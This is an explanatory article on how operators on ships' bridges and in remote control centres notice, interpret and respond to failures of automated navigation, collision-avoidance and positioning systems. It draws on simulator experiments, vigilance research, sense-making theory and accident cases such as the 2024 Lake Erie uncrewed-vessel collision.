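# How operators respond when AI-assisted ship control systems fail

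## What AI-assisted ship control systems do and how they fail

Many ships and ferries now steer, avoid collisions and hold position under software control, while a person, the operator, watches and steps in when the software fails. The operator may work on the bridge or in a remote operations centre (ROC), a control room away from the vessel where staff monitor or steer it, called a shore control centre in older papers. A ship that can operate to some degree without human control is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), a term from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping.

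The doctoral thesis *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023) points out that ships able to navigate without a crew still depend on remote supervisors, who watch several vessels at once and take over when needed. How well these supervisors respond depends first on what the software does and what they can see when it goes wrong.

### The main systems

An autopilot keeps a ship on the heading the officer has ordered by comparing it with the compass reading and moving the rudder to correct any difference. Track control also keeps the ship on a planned route, using its position from a satellite receiver and correcting for wind and current that push the hull sideways. Dynamic positioning (DP) keeps a vessel over one spot, or moves it very slowly, by dividing the necessary push among several thrusters.

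All three are usually conventional automation, with control rules written in advance by engineers rather than learned from data. This makes their behaviour easier to predict, but they can still fail. Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues describe one failure in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*. During early tests in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway, the DP system of a small-scale version of the passenger ferry AutoFerry dropped out and the craft ran into the harbour. The paper adds that, as of early 2021, nobody was systematically collecting data on such failures and the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it.

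Collision-avoidance software tracks nearby vessels using radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method. Every few moments, the software simulates a limited set of course and speed changes. It gives each one a penalty score based on the collision risk, any breach of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) and the effort of the manoeuvre, then selects the one with the lowest score. An advisory version shows the result to the officer, and an autonomous version carries it out. Both versions choose the manoeuvre using geometry and written rules, without machine learning.

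Ship control systems use machine learning mostly to interpret sensor data. Neural networks trained on labelled images separate water from obstacles in camera images and pick out other vessels. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, list similar networks that recognise objects in laser scans. Such detectors label a narrow range of categories, and Christensen and colleagues note that the training data leaves out many rare hazards, such as a boat on fire. They propose using a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes in images and text and has been trained on internet-scale data. In their proof of concept, *Semantic Lookout*, the model receives a camera image with several pre-checked paths drawn on it. It selects one cautious path, or has the vessel hold position, until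 an operator takes over.

An autonomous navigation system connects these parts by combining the sensor data, planning a path and sending commands to the rudder and engines. In remote operation, the operator works off the ship at an ROC, and a data link carries video and instrument readings to the ROC and commands back to the ship. Neither has to involve machine learning. Zhang and colleagues define a MASS as a vessel that uses AI to operate without human supervision, but the definition in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which is voluntary and has been in effect since July 2026, does not mention AI. Calling every MASS an "AI ship" can mislead, because a failure aboard one may well start in a thruster controller or a radio link that contains no AI.

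### Degrees of autonomy, control and supervision

In 2021 IMO adopted a scheme of four degrees of autonomy, which much of the research still uses.

| Degree | Type of ship | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board; some operations may run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control |
| 2 | Remotely controlled, seafarers on board | An operator at another location |
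| 3 | Remotely controlled, no seafarers on board | An operator at another location |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and acts on them |

Degree 1 causes confusion because almost any modern ship has automated processes and decision support. Crossley (2026) explained in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice for clients of the marine insurer West, that the IMO devised the degrees for a review of existing conventions and never meant them as labels for conventional ships. In Crossley's reading, a ship's status depends on whether automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control, so a fully crewed ship with an autopilot and an integrated bridge is not a MASS.

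IMO built the MASS Code around "modes of operation" instead of degrees of autonomy. The description of a mode should state, for each function, whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, who or what supervises it, and from where. This fits practice better than assigning one degree to the whole ship. Hoem and colleagues describe voyages on which a captain or a remote centre controls the vessel closely in heavy traffic and leaves control to the computers in quiet open water.

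Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. Human-factors researchers describe a person who gives commands and makes decisions as "in the loop", and a person who watches an automated system do so as "on the loop". *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research on people who work with uncrewed vehicles, reports that operators who do either job from land lose "ship sense", the knowledge a navigator gets from feeling the hull move and looking out of the window.

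Supervision can be active or passive. Zhang and colleagues describe a backup operator, who keeps evaluating the navigation picture and decides whether to step in, and a passive operator, who stands by until the system requests help. A takeover is any change of control from the system to the operator. It is called a handover if the system requests it and an unprompted takeover if the operator starts it without a request. Passive supervision relies entirely on handovers, so if the system does not detect its own failure, it sends no request and the operator keeps waiting.

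Designers try to decide in advance when the software may be in charge. They design the vessel and its control functions for a set of conditions called the operational envelope, which covers the sea area, weather, radio coverage and traffic density. IMO's template, for example, suggests setting a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The envelope also specifies which situations the automation must handle and which fall to people, and Hoem and colleagues emphasize this division. A single function can exceed its own narrower limits while the ship as a whole stays inside the envelope, which IMO calls a degraded state. A ship that leaves the envelope should enter a fallback state, a planned low-risk condition such as stopping or holding position.

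### Five kinds of failure, as the operator sees them

This section sorts failures by how they appear to the operator, rather than by the part that broke, as an engineer might, because the operator has only the displays, the alarms and perhaps the view from the window to go on. The five kinds below can overlap, and one can turn into another.

An announced failure is one that triggers an alert. For example, if someone jams the satellite signals near a port, the receiver loses its position fix, the track control system sounds an alarm, and the officer steers by hand. IMO also lists the loss of a backup system and a critical function that is about to exceed its design limits as reasons for an alert. The operator then knows that something is wrong but often doesn't know the cause. A "position lost" alert could result from either jamming or a broken antenna.

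A silent failure is one that the system does not detect or announce. The hazard analysis for AutoFerry, which Hoem and colleagues summarise, identified kayaks in the channel as hard to detect. If the sensors miss a kayak, the operator's screen looks the same as it would if the water were empty. The equipment reports no fault because its own checks find none.

Sometimes the system produces an answer that is plausible but wrong. Christensen and colleagues use the example of a diver-down flag, which warns that people are in the water. Conventional collision-avoidance software cannot read the flag, so it could plot a path that follows its programmed rules and clears the dive boat by a comfortable distance but runs over the divers. Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, can mislead navigation systems in a similar way, so that the chart shows the ship on its planned track while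 the ship moves steadily away from it. No alarm sounds in these cases either, but the operator is worse off than with a blank screen because the display provides evidence for the wrong conclusion.

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which control mode is active or who has control, even though the equipment may be working perfectly. For example, a ferry officer might press a button to pass control to the ROC and step back from the console without noticing that the transfer has not gone through. The operator ashore sees the request but waits, assuming that the bridge will keep steering until the transfer is complete, so each thinks the other has control. To prevent this, IMO asks that the ship and the ROC both clearly show which location has control, and that only one location can exercise it at a time.

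A lost or delayed link matters most when the operator is ashore. If the link fails completely, the operator can't see or steer, and the vessel has to reach a fallback state without help. The effect of a delay is less obvious. A ferry at 10 knots covers about 5 metres every second, so video that reaches the ROC two seconds late shows it about 10 metres behind its true position. That hardly matters in open water, but near a quay it could lead the operator to reverse the engines too late, and the command then takes more time to reach the ship.

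### Situation awareness and sense-making

Research on how people handle such failures repeatedly uses two ideas from psychology, situation awareness and sense-making. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. IMO's definition has the same three parts and also covers the condition of the ship's own systems. Sense-making means building, testing and replacing an explanation of what is going on. Hoem and colleagues define it as a continuous process of interpreting cues to establish situational awareness "in a social context", which includes colleagues, other ships and traffic controllers as well as the operator's own thoughts.

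For example, suppose an autonomous ferry is crossing a harbour when another vessel approaches from its starboard side. One of the ferry's thrusters loses power, so the ferry slows and the wind pushes its bow round to starboard. The operator in the ROC can see the correct position and speed of both vessels and every other target, but concludes that the collision-avoidance software is giving way, as the rules require. The operator expects the ferry to resume its course once the other vessel has passed, but it will keep turning towards the quay.

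This operator has perceived everything on the screen and could correctly say where the other vessels were. By the strict definition, situation awareness has still failed at the stage of understanding, and therefore at projection too. But this describes only what the operator knows. Sense-making concerns how the operator arrived at that explanation and what could make them abandon it. Either the thruster's power reading or the absence of a new planned path on the chart would settle the matter, but an operator who is satisfied with an explanation has little reason to check. Researchers call such an explanation a frame because it determines what a person looks for and how they interpret what they find.

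People on conventional ships can hold a wrong explanation just as firmly. In late 2018 the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with an oil tanker in waters where a traffic centre was monitoring shipping. According to *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations* (Johnsen and Porathe, eds., 2021), the Accident Investigation Board Norway traced the collision to the frigate crew's misunderstanding of the situation, and also criticised the traffic centre and the tanker. One chapter puts much of the blame on the frigate's bridge, which was noisy and had poor alarms and badly configured equipment. The accident is evidence about people and bridge design, not autonomous navigation, but it suggests that more information alone will not protect an operator who has misread what is already there.

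### The steps of a response

The operator must respond to any failure in the same five steps: notice, explain, decide, take control and stabilise. On the ferry with the failed thruster, the operator must first notice that the turn needs attention, then realise that the ferry is turning because it is losing thrust, not because it is giving way. They must then decide whether to step in and, if so, whether to use the remaining thrusters, drop the anchor or warn the other vessel. To take control, they switch to the right mode and confirm that the ferry responds. To stabilise the ferry, they stop the swing and bring it to a condition it can hold safely, possibly far from its destination.

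In practice, operators may not follow these steps in order. An operator may slow the vessel before knowing the cause, and the way it answers the controls may then reveal the cause. But each kind of failure tends to disrupt a particular step. A silent failure gives the operator nothing to notice. A plausible but wrong output leads the operator to the wrong explanation, and mode confusion can prevent the operator from carrying out a correct decision when taking control. When the link is down, an operator ashore may fully understand the problem but be unable to act on it. Even when the system announces a failure, the operator must still complete the remaining steps in the available time, which runs from the start of the hazard until nobody can prevent the harm. Some of that time may have passed before the alarm sounds.

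## Why monitoring operators miss failures

An operator who has watched a ship run itself for hours is poorly prepared to notice a failure. Before anything goes wrong, the operator's attention fades, they check less often because earlier checks found nothing, and their understanding of the situation goes out of date. A failure that triggers no alarm can then go unnoticed for a long time, and even when an alarm sounds, the operator may no longer know what the ship was doing.

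### How attention fades

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare signal vigilance. The classic evidence that it declines is a laboratory experiment Norman Mackworth described in 1950, in which people watched a clock and noted each time the hand skipped a second. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a Leiden University thesis on remote ship operators, reports that the participants' performance dropped after about 30 minutes. A navigator's watch is more varied than this task, so half an hour is not a fixed limit at sea. But an operator ashore who follows one trouble-free ship across open water has a similar task, because the picture hardly changes and the signal may never come.

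Having too little to do may itself be harmful. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to match an undemanding task, so less is available when demand suddenly rises. Arholm adds that underload is harder to detect than overload.

People also check equipment less once it has proved reliable. Arholm cites laboratory experiments from 1993 and 2003 in which people caught fewer failures of an automated system the more reliable it was. Suppose an officer takes over the watch at midnight on a ship under track control. For the first hour, the officer compares the ship's position with the planned route every five minutes and finds the ship on it each time. By three o'clock, the checks are 20 minutes apart, with paperwork in between. If the track control fails without an alarm just after one of these checks, the ship may drift off the route for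 20 minutes before the officer looks again.

An officer who monitors an automated system falls out of the loop, which means losing track of the situation because the system has been doing the work. Steering by hand requires the officer to keep predicting where the ship will go next, but an officer watching an autopilot can stop predicting without consequence until the autopilot fails. The officer must then work out how far the ship has strayed, where the nearest shallow water is and which control mode is active before doing anything useful. Arholm draws on the work of Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level definition of situation awareness, and notes that out-of-the-loop operators are slow to realise that they need to step in and perform worse once they do.

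### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why engineers keep creating monitoring jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about conventional automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the automation, even though people are poor at monitoring for long periods. That person also gets the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

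An officer who seldom steers by hand also gets worse at it, yet a takeover is most likely when the autopilot cannot handle the conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

She also pointed out that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the person monitoring it can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An officer using collision-avoidance software is in this position.

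Bainbridge's essay is an analysis, not an experiment, so it cannot predict how often a ship's officer will miss a fault. But it explains why better automation may not solve the problem. In 2017, Endsley called this the "automation conundrum", in which operators tend to become more complacent as the automation becomes more robust.

### When checking less is reasonable

Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove this. Operators have several things to watch and other work to do, so even one who divides their attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a well-informed operator would have looked, then show that the actual operator looked less often.

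A simple calculation shows why looking less often can be sensible. Suppose that failures start at random at a rate of λ per hour, that each check costs the operator c in time taken from other work, and that an unseen failure does D of damage per hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure waits T/2 hours on average before the operator sees it. The total cost per hour is then

c/T + λDT/2

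which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λD)). If the equipment becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. An operator who drifts from a check every three minutes to one every half hour may simply be responding to the equipment's record.

This defence is weak at sea because it assumes that damage builds up steadily. A ship that strays from its route usually suffers no damage until it hits something. If it can reach a shoal ten minutes after the failure begins, an operator who checks every half hour will notice only about one failure in three before the ship runs aground. A checking interval that makes good use of the operator's time can therefore be too long to catch a failure before an accident. Whoever gives that operator paperwork, or five more ships to watch, is partly responsible for the interval.

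### Experiments on the bridge

A bridge-simulator experiment published in 2022 tested whether trained navigators would notice a subtle fault in equipment they trusted. Of the 28 participants, 14 were qualified officers preparing to become chief mates and 14 were cadets in their final phase of training. All had at least a year at sea. Each stood watch alone on a simulated bulk carrier, which was making 14 knots on autopilot in open water by day. Participants also filled in quizzes, a worksheet and a logbook, to imitate the paperwork of a real watch.

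After an oncoming ship had passed, the gyrocompass began to drift. The autopilot followed the false reading, so the ship slowly turned while the heading display still read 000 degrees. The clouds and nearby ships moved across the view and the magnetic compass clicked, all signs that the ship was turning. An off-track alarm sounded once the ship was 20 degrees off course, just under seven minutes after the drift began. The exercise ended about four minutes later.

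Of the 28 participants, seven reacted to the fault before the alarm, five reacted after it, and 16 never reacted. The fastest reaction took 213 seconds. For those who never reacted, the ship had sailed about 4.8 kilometres with the fault by the end. Participants yawned and looked at their watches and phones. Only one of those who completed more than half of the paperwork reacted to the fault, and that was after the alarm.

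Each participant also did an exercise with no navigation fault, in which fire alarms rang every 90 seconds as part of an announced test. Nine of the 12 people who caught the drifting compass had done the fire-alarm exercise first. The researchers suggest that this exercise left them more alert. That may seem surprising, because a long run of false alarms could teach people to ignore the next one.

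Stated attitudes were a poor guide to behaviour. Among those who did the fire-alarm exercise first, the people who missed the fault said they did not trust autonomous systems. Extra training in automated systems made no visible difference either. Five of the 14 people with extra training caught the fault, compared with seven of the 14 without it.

Doing the paperwork was not obviously complacent, because there was no land nearby and little traffic, but the navigators' failure to react to the alarm is much harder to defend. Looking at the radar and the heading indicator more often would not have helped, since both showed the false heading. The navigators could have detected the drift only by checking something independent, such as the magnetic compass or the view outside. The experiment had no group without paperwork, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to distraction. The exercise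 also lasted only 20 minutes, so it provides little evidence about the fourth hour of a watch.

The larger experiment followed a smaller study by Pazouki and colleagues (2018), which tested 12 people with an automation failure that triggered no alarm. According to Arholm, only one person without specific training recognised the failure, and the researchers blamed ineffective monitoring and over-reliance on the automation. Arholm gives conflicting accounts of whether all 12 people or only some of them lacked the training, so the study does not give a reliable failure rate, but its result is consistent with that of the larger experiment.

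*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) compared automated with manual steering, which neither of the experiments above did. Its participants were 16 students in Berlin who had no boating licence. Each took a simulated 75-metre coastal ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, one by hand and the other on autopilot. Half the students had a light extra workload, such as cancelling a fuel alarm. The other half also had to turn their view when signalled and memorise numbers after a phone rang.

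The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route, hid the screen and asked the students about the situation. The autopilot and the heavier workload each lowered scores, and the two effects added up. Students with both scored lowest, so the autopilot did not make up for the heavier workload.

The autopilot had the most harmful effect on projection, the third part of situation awareness. It did not significantly affect overall scores for perception or comprehension, but students using it were worse at saying how many vessels were close by and better at recalling buildings on the shore. They had apparently looked around more, but less at what mattered for the ship.

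The finding about projection calls for caution because the two questions that measured it asked for the distance to the next turning point and the change of course there, which a person needs to know when steering by hand but not when the autopilot is steering. Nothing failed in this experiment, so it measured how well people followed the situation, not whether they would have caught a fault. The finding still fits the idea of falling out of the loop, because the students could describe much of the present situation but had stopped working out what came next.

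### What an operator ashore loses

In the 2022 experiment, someone looking out from the bridge could see a turn that the heading display did not show. An operator ashore may have no such view, and also loses the rest of a navigator's ship sense, such as feeling the roll change as the ship turns across the waves or hearing the engine's sound change. These cues are useful because they do not depend on the instruments that may be at fault.

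An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) receives information about the ship only through sensors and has to find it on a screen. A crew member may notice an odd vibration without looking for it, but the operator learns of it only if a sensor can detect it and a display or alarm shows it.

The European project MUNIN, which studied uncrewed cargo ships for ocean voyages, ran early trials of this work. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) put four master mariners and a ship engineer through five scenarios over two days in a prototype ROC. The person acting as operator watched six ships, each with a dashboard of nine panels showing green, yellow or red flags. The scenarios included two engine faults, heavy weather, and another ship that broke the collision regulations.

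One operator missed an alarm while concentrating on something else. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," a participant said. Operators who did see the alarms had trouble judging how urgent they were. They could not feel the waves or hear the engines, so they asked for video and sound from the ship, and one said they had no "sense of the urgency". Some alarms also left operators too little time to react.

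The loss of awareness also affected the team. In the collision scenario, the operator expected to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, had not been following the ship and first had to catch up through conversation and shared screens.

Man and colleagues acknowledge that some of the software was unfinished and that technical glitches affected the results. The trials had only five participants and no comparison group on a real bridge, so they cannot show how much of the trouble came from being ashore. Still, the participants' experience at sea did not automatically give them awareness of a ship when they worked from an office. The researchers concluded that alarms set for a crew on board may sound too late for people ashore, who need extra time to understand the situation.

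### Dividing attention among several ships

MUNIN planned for each operator to watch six ships. Arholm describes the proposed routine as five minutes of active monitoring for each ship, followed by 30 minutes of passive monitoring of them all. Each ship would therefore get one close look an hour. A silent failure that starts just after the operator has moved on could go unnoticed until the next close look 55 minutes later, and in that time a ship at 10 knots travels about nine nautical miles. Arholm notes that MUNIN's final report did not explain how the project chose six ships or tested the routine.

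Arholm therefore ran an experiment at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Thirteen men took part, including maritime students, current and former mariners and traffic-centre staff. Four watched one simulated ship, four watched three and five watched six. Each did four 30-minute sessions. Nothing was set to go wrong in the first session. In the others, a vessel came towards one of the ships head-on, another vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failed, which turned a small status display red without any sound.

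The men with one ship reported a lighter workload and better awareness than those with six. Their reactions to the incidents did not follow the same pattern:

| Ships watched | Reported workload (higher is heavier) | Reported awareness (higher is worse) | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

The differences in reaction time were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that extra ships do no harm, because with groups of four only a very large effect would have been significant. The men's own ratings could not replace measures of performance, because those who felt more aware thought they had done better but had not kept their ships further from other vessels.

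Arholm's observations of what went wrong are more informative than the averages. Everyone watching more than one ship focused too much on one of them at some point, and many of the neglected ships ran aground or collided. Twice in the uneventful first session, a man watching six ships slowed one by hand, turned to the others and came back to find it aground. Selecting a ship on the status display changed the radar picture but not the control window, so some participants took control of the wrong ship. Arholm calls this "ship confusion", by analogy with mode confusion. The red light for the rudder failure was in the corner of a side screen, and most of the men noticed it late.

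The men who watched a single ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. Four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. Participants' estimates of how many ships one person could safely watch ranged from two to more than ten. Most kept doubting the automation, so they may have watched more closely than an operator would after months without trouble. A later Norwegian ferry experiment, covered in the section on takeover time, varied both the length of monitoring and the number of ferries.

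Even an operator who never loses concentration can be busy with one ship when another needs help. Suppose that an operator watches N vessels, that each needs help at random at a rate r, and that handling a call takes a time h. During one call, the other N − 1 vessels make (N − 1)rh calls on average. If the calls are independent of each other, the chance that at least one arrives is

P = 1 − exp(−(N − 1)rh)

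Take six vessels that each need help once every ten hours, with 15 minutes to handle a call. Then (N − 1)rh is 5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.125, and P is about 12%. The six vessels together make 0.6 calls an hour, so a second call would arrive during an earlier one about once every 14 hours of work. The chance rises with both the number of vessels and the handling time:

| Vessels | 15 minutes per call | 30 minutes per call |
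|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% |

These figures are too low if vessels tend to get into difficulty together. Ships in the same area meet the same storm, and a jammer can cut off satellite signals for all of them at once. A software update may also introduce the same fault on every ship that receives it. Suppose one call in ten has a shared cause that makes at least one other vessel call too. For six vessels and 15-minute calls, the chance of a second call then rises from 12% to about 21%. The formula also leaves out silent failures, which produce no call and are harder to spot while the operator is busy with another ship.

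### Two collisions in 2024

On the evening of 10 August 2024, an uncrewed research craft was holding its position on Lake Erie, about six miles off Monroe, Michigan. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 nearly 16 feet long and shaped like a surfboard, belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). According to WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*, researchers planned to guide it towards the shore the next day to take water samples and look for harmful algae.

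The craft was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to set points on its own whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). It could not assess nearby traffic or move out of the way. The remote pilot responsible for it was working from home, and its navigation cameras were off (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*).

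At about 19:12 a 45-foot recreational boat hit the research craft at roughly 20 knots. The boat heeled over and threw its operator to the deck. He got up, pulled both throttles to stop and called a towing service. He had minor injuries, and his boat needed about $100,000 of repairs. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss. It had jammed in the boat's starboard propeller unit, so both vessels had to go to a marina together. WTOL describes the object under the boat as unidentified until NOAA claimed it. NOAA's incident log (2024) records that on 12 August the Coast Guard was asking how the craft operated, what lights it carried and how it avoided collisions.

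The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026 as report MIR-26-32. It judged the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient for an area that recreational boats often cross, and found that the craft had no proper lookout. The craft's hold mode kept it in place as designed, and nothing on the craft had broken down. The pilot was responsible for watching for traffic but was not doing so. The craft could not request a handover because it could not recognise an approaching boat.

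Only nearly continuous monitoring could have given the pilot a chance to act. At 20 knots the boat covered a nautical mile every three minutes, so a glance every ten minutes would probably have missed it. With the cameras on and someone watching them, the pilot might have seen the boat in time to try to move the craft. Given the traffic in the area, NOAA could also have chosen another place or watched more closely. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to what each craft can do by itself, where it operates and in which mode.

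An attentive pilot could have seen the danger and still been unable to prevent the collision, because monitoring could not have made the craft easier for the boat's operator to see. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water. The NTSB put the waves at three feet, while the local sheriff's office put them at two, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. The craft's fibreglass hull would have reflected little radar energy, and it had no horn for the pilot to warn the boat. AIS would have revealed the craft's position, but the boat's operator had his AIS, radar and chart plotter off, as the law allowed for a boat of that size. Even with six decades of experience, he had little chance of spotting the craft at cruising speed.

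The US Coast Guard used a more demanding arrangement on the Great Lakes in 2026. Human pilots in three time zones controlled six 33-foot Saildrone craft, fitted with radar, AIS and a camera, around the clock from April to November (MarineLink, *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation*, 2026). This shows that continuous watching is feasible for a small fleet, but the article does not include near-miss records that would help show how much safer it is.

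Three days before the Lake Erie collision, a 16-foot autonomous craft struck a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the test required the craft's anti-collision system to be off. A reduced crew was observing from a separate vessel just north of the collision. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact, and the scull was a total loss.

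With the anti-collision system off, the observers were the main safeguard against the craft hitting someone. Their job mattered even more because a rower in a scull faces backwards and may not see a vessel ahead. Unlike the pilot on Lake Erie, the observers were close to the scene, but their watching was unlikely to prevent the collision unless they noticed the scull early and could stop or turn the craft at once. The test's planners could have protected the rower without relying on anyone's attention by keeping the craft away from other river users while the system was off.

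## How operators work out what has gone wrong, and where this breaks down

When operators try to work out the cause of a problem they have noticed, they usually start from a frame, an explanation they already hold of what the vessel is doing. They often have to give up that explanation to find the real cause.

### From a cue to an explanation

Klein, Moon and Hoffman set out the data/frame theory of how people make sense of a situation in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006). According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, it has gained more ground than any other theory of sense-making among researchers who study how experts make decisions in real settings. In *FOCUS* (2007), Sieck, Klein and colleagues developed and tested the theory over three years for the US Army. They define sense-making as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. People use the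 frame they already have to pick out and interpret cues, and those cues may lead them to change the frame.

Operators start from one or two cues, which Sieck and colleagues call anchors. For the operator of the ferry with the failed thruster, the anchors are the ferry's turn to starboard and the vessel approaching on that side, which together suggest that the software is giving way to that vessel.

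The operator then uses this frame to decide which cues to look for next. They think the ferry is giving way, so they check when the other vessel will pass but not the thruster's power, and everything they find fits the frame.

Then a mismatch appears. The other vessel passes, but the ferry keeps turning. The operator can respond in three ways:

- They can explain the mismatch away, for example by assuming that the software is leaving a generous margin. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments "knowledge shields".
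- They can question the frame by asking why the ferry is still turning, without yet having another answer.
- They can replace the frame. If the ferry has lost thrust, its low speed, which had looked like caution, becomes a symptom. The operator's goal also changes, from waiting for the ferry to resume its course to stopping the swing.

The theory also says that a person with two possible frames can compare them by looking for a cue on which they differ, and that a person with no frame has to search for one. People move between all the activities it describes in no fixed order.

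Sieck and colleagues also argue that even experts lack a complete mental model of a complex system, and instead build an explanation when they need one from fragments such as "a stopped thruster lets the wind take the bow". *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) makes the same point about pilots, who cannot understand every system in a modern airliner in detail. An officer learns many such fragments about rudders and engines over a career, but can learn far fewer about a neural network that labels camera images, because its mistakes may follow no pattern that a person can state as a rule.

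### Acting before the cause is clear

Karl Weick, the organisational theorist who introduced the idea of sense-making in 1995, stressed that people act in order to understand a situation, and that their actions change it. Suppose an officer suspects that the rudder has jammed. Moving the wheel and watching the bow is a good test. But if the officer first slows the ship, which may be a wise precaution, less water flows past the rudder and the ship responds poorly to the wheel even if the rudder is working. The officer could then mistake the poor response for evidence of a jam.

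The psychologist Ulric Neisser had described a similar loop in 1976, now known as the perceptual cycle. Information from the world triggers a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema guides what the person does and where they look, which brings in new information and restarts the cycle. Neisser's model emphasises where an explanation comes from, while the data/frame theory explains more fully what people do when it stops fitting the data.

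*Maritime autonomous surface ships* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022) uses the perceptual cycle to study remote operators. It examines an aircraft accident because remote pilots, like operators in an ROC, rely on sensors and screens. When the same group reviewed the research for *What factors may influence decision-making*, they knew of no MASS accident they could use as a case study.

On 13 June 2018, a crew in a ground control station at West Wales Airport was landing a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed military surveillance aircraft, with an automatic system flying the approach. The aircraft touched the runway, but the system did not sense the contact, so it aborted the landing to try again. By then the aircraft had drifted sideways over the grass. The crew saw the grass on the video feed and concluded that the aircraft had landed on it. The pilot pressed the manual abort button four seconds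 after the system had already aborted, saw no response, and cut the engine two seconds later. The aircraft fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

The crew's belief fit everything they were attending to. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown. Aircraft had drifted off the centreline at this airport before, so the drift did not seem strange. The crew also knew from trials that a Watchkeeper slows quickly on grass and that they would have to cut the engine fast. The evidence against their belief was on another display, which showed an inconspicuous abort alert, the flight mode, the altitude and the rate of climb. A crew member who looked there for the next landing stage, "ground contact", would have seen that the aircraft had not reached it.

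Lynch and colleagues built their model from the official accident report with the help of four specialists, so it shows how the belief could have formed, not what the pilots thought. Other crews have had this problem too. They cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which 38% of the causal factors were unsafe acts, and 53% of those (about a fifth of all causal factors) were errors of judgement or decision.

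Ships are slower than aircraft, so their operators should have more than the six seconds the Watchkeeper crew had. But ships also take longer to respond, so operators have to decide earlier. The video feed's effect on the Watchkeeper crew is a more direct warning for an ROC. The camera was there for surveillance, and the crew had turned it to face backwards for the landing, yet they found its picture more compelling than the instruments.

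### Where the search goes wrong

Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 airline pilots, averaging nearly 11,000 flight hours, about times when something in the cockpit surprised them. From 48 cases, they identified nine kinds of difficulty in finding a new frame. These included picking out subtle cues, knowing what the automation was doing, handling several goals in little time, and identifying the right action. The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers did not try to measure how common each difficulty was. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues later built a broader model of how crews and automation work together to keep control. Five breakdowns seem especially relevant to ships, and opaque or adaptive AI could make each worse.

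Sometimes the vessel does something that fits no frame the operator has from experience or training, and looking for an explanation can become dangerous. *What factors may influence decision-making* describes an airliner that struck the seawall at Boston's Logan airport in 1973. Its crew had been trying to interpret an automated flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, instead of watching their height, heading and speed.

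When conventional equipment behaves oddly, an operator may be able to trace the problem to a known fault. But a ferry that uses a neural network to detect obstacles might swerve in empty water because the network misidentified a reflection as a hull. No part has broken, the system logs no fault, and the ferry may behave normally on the next crossing. The operator may never find out why it swerved, and during the event it may be more useful to check whether the ferry's course is safe than to look for the cause.

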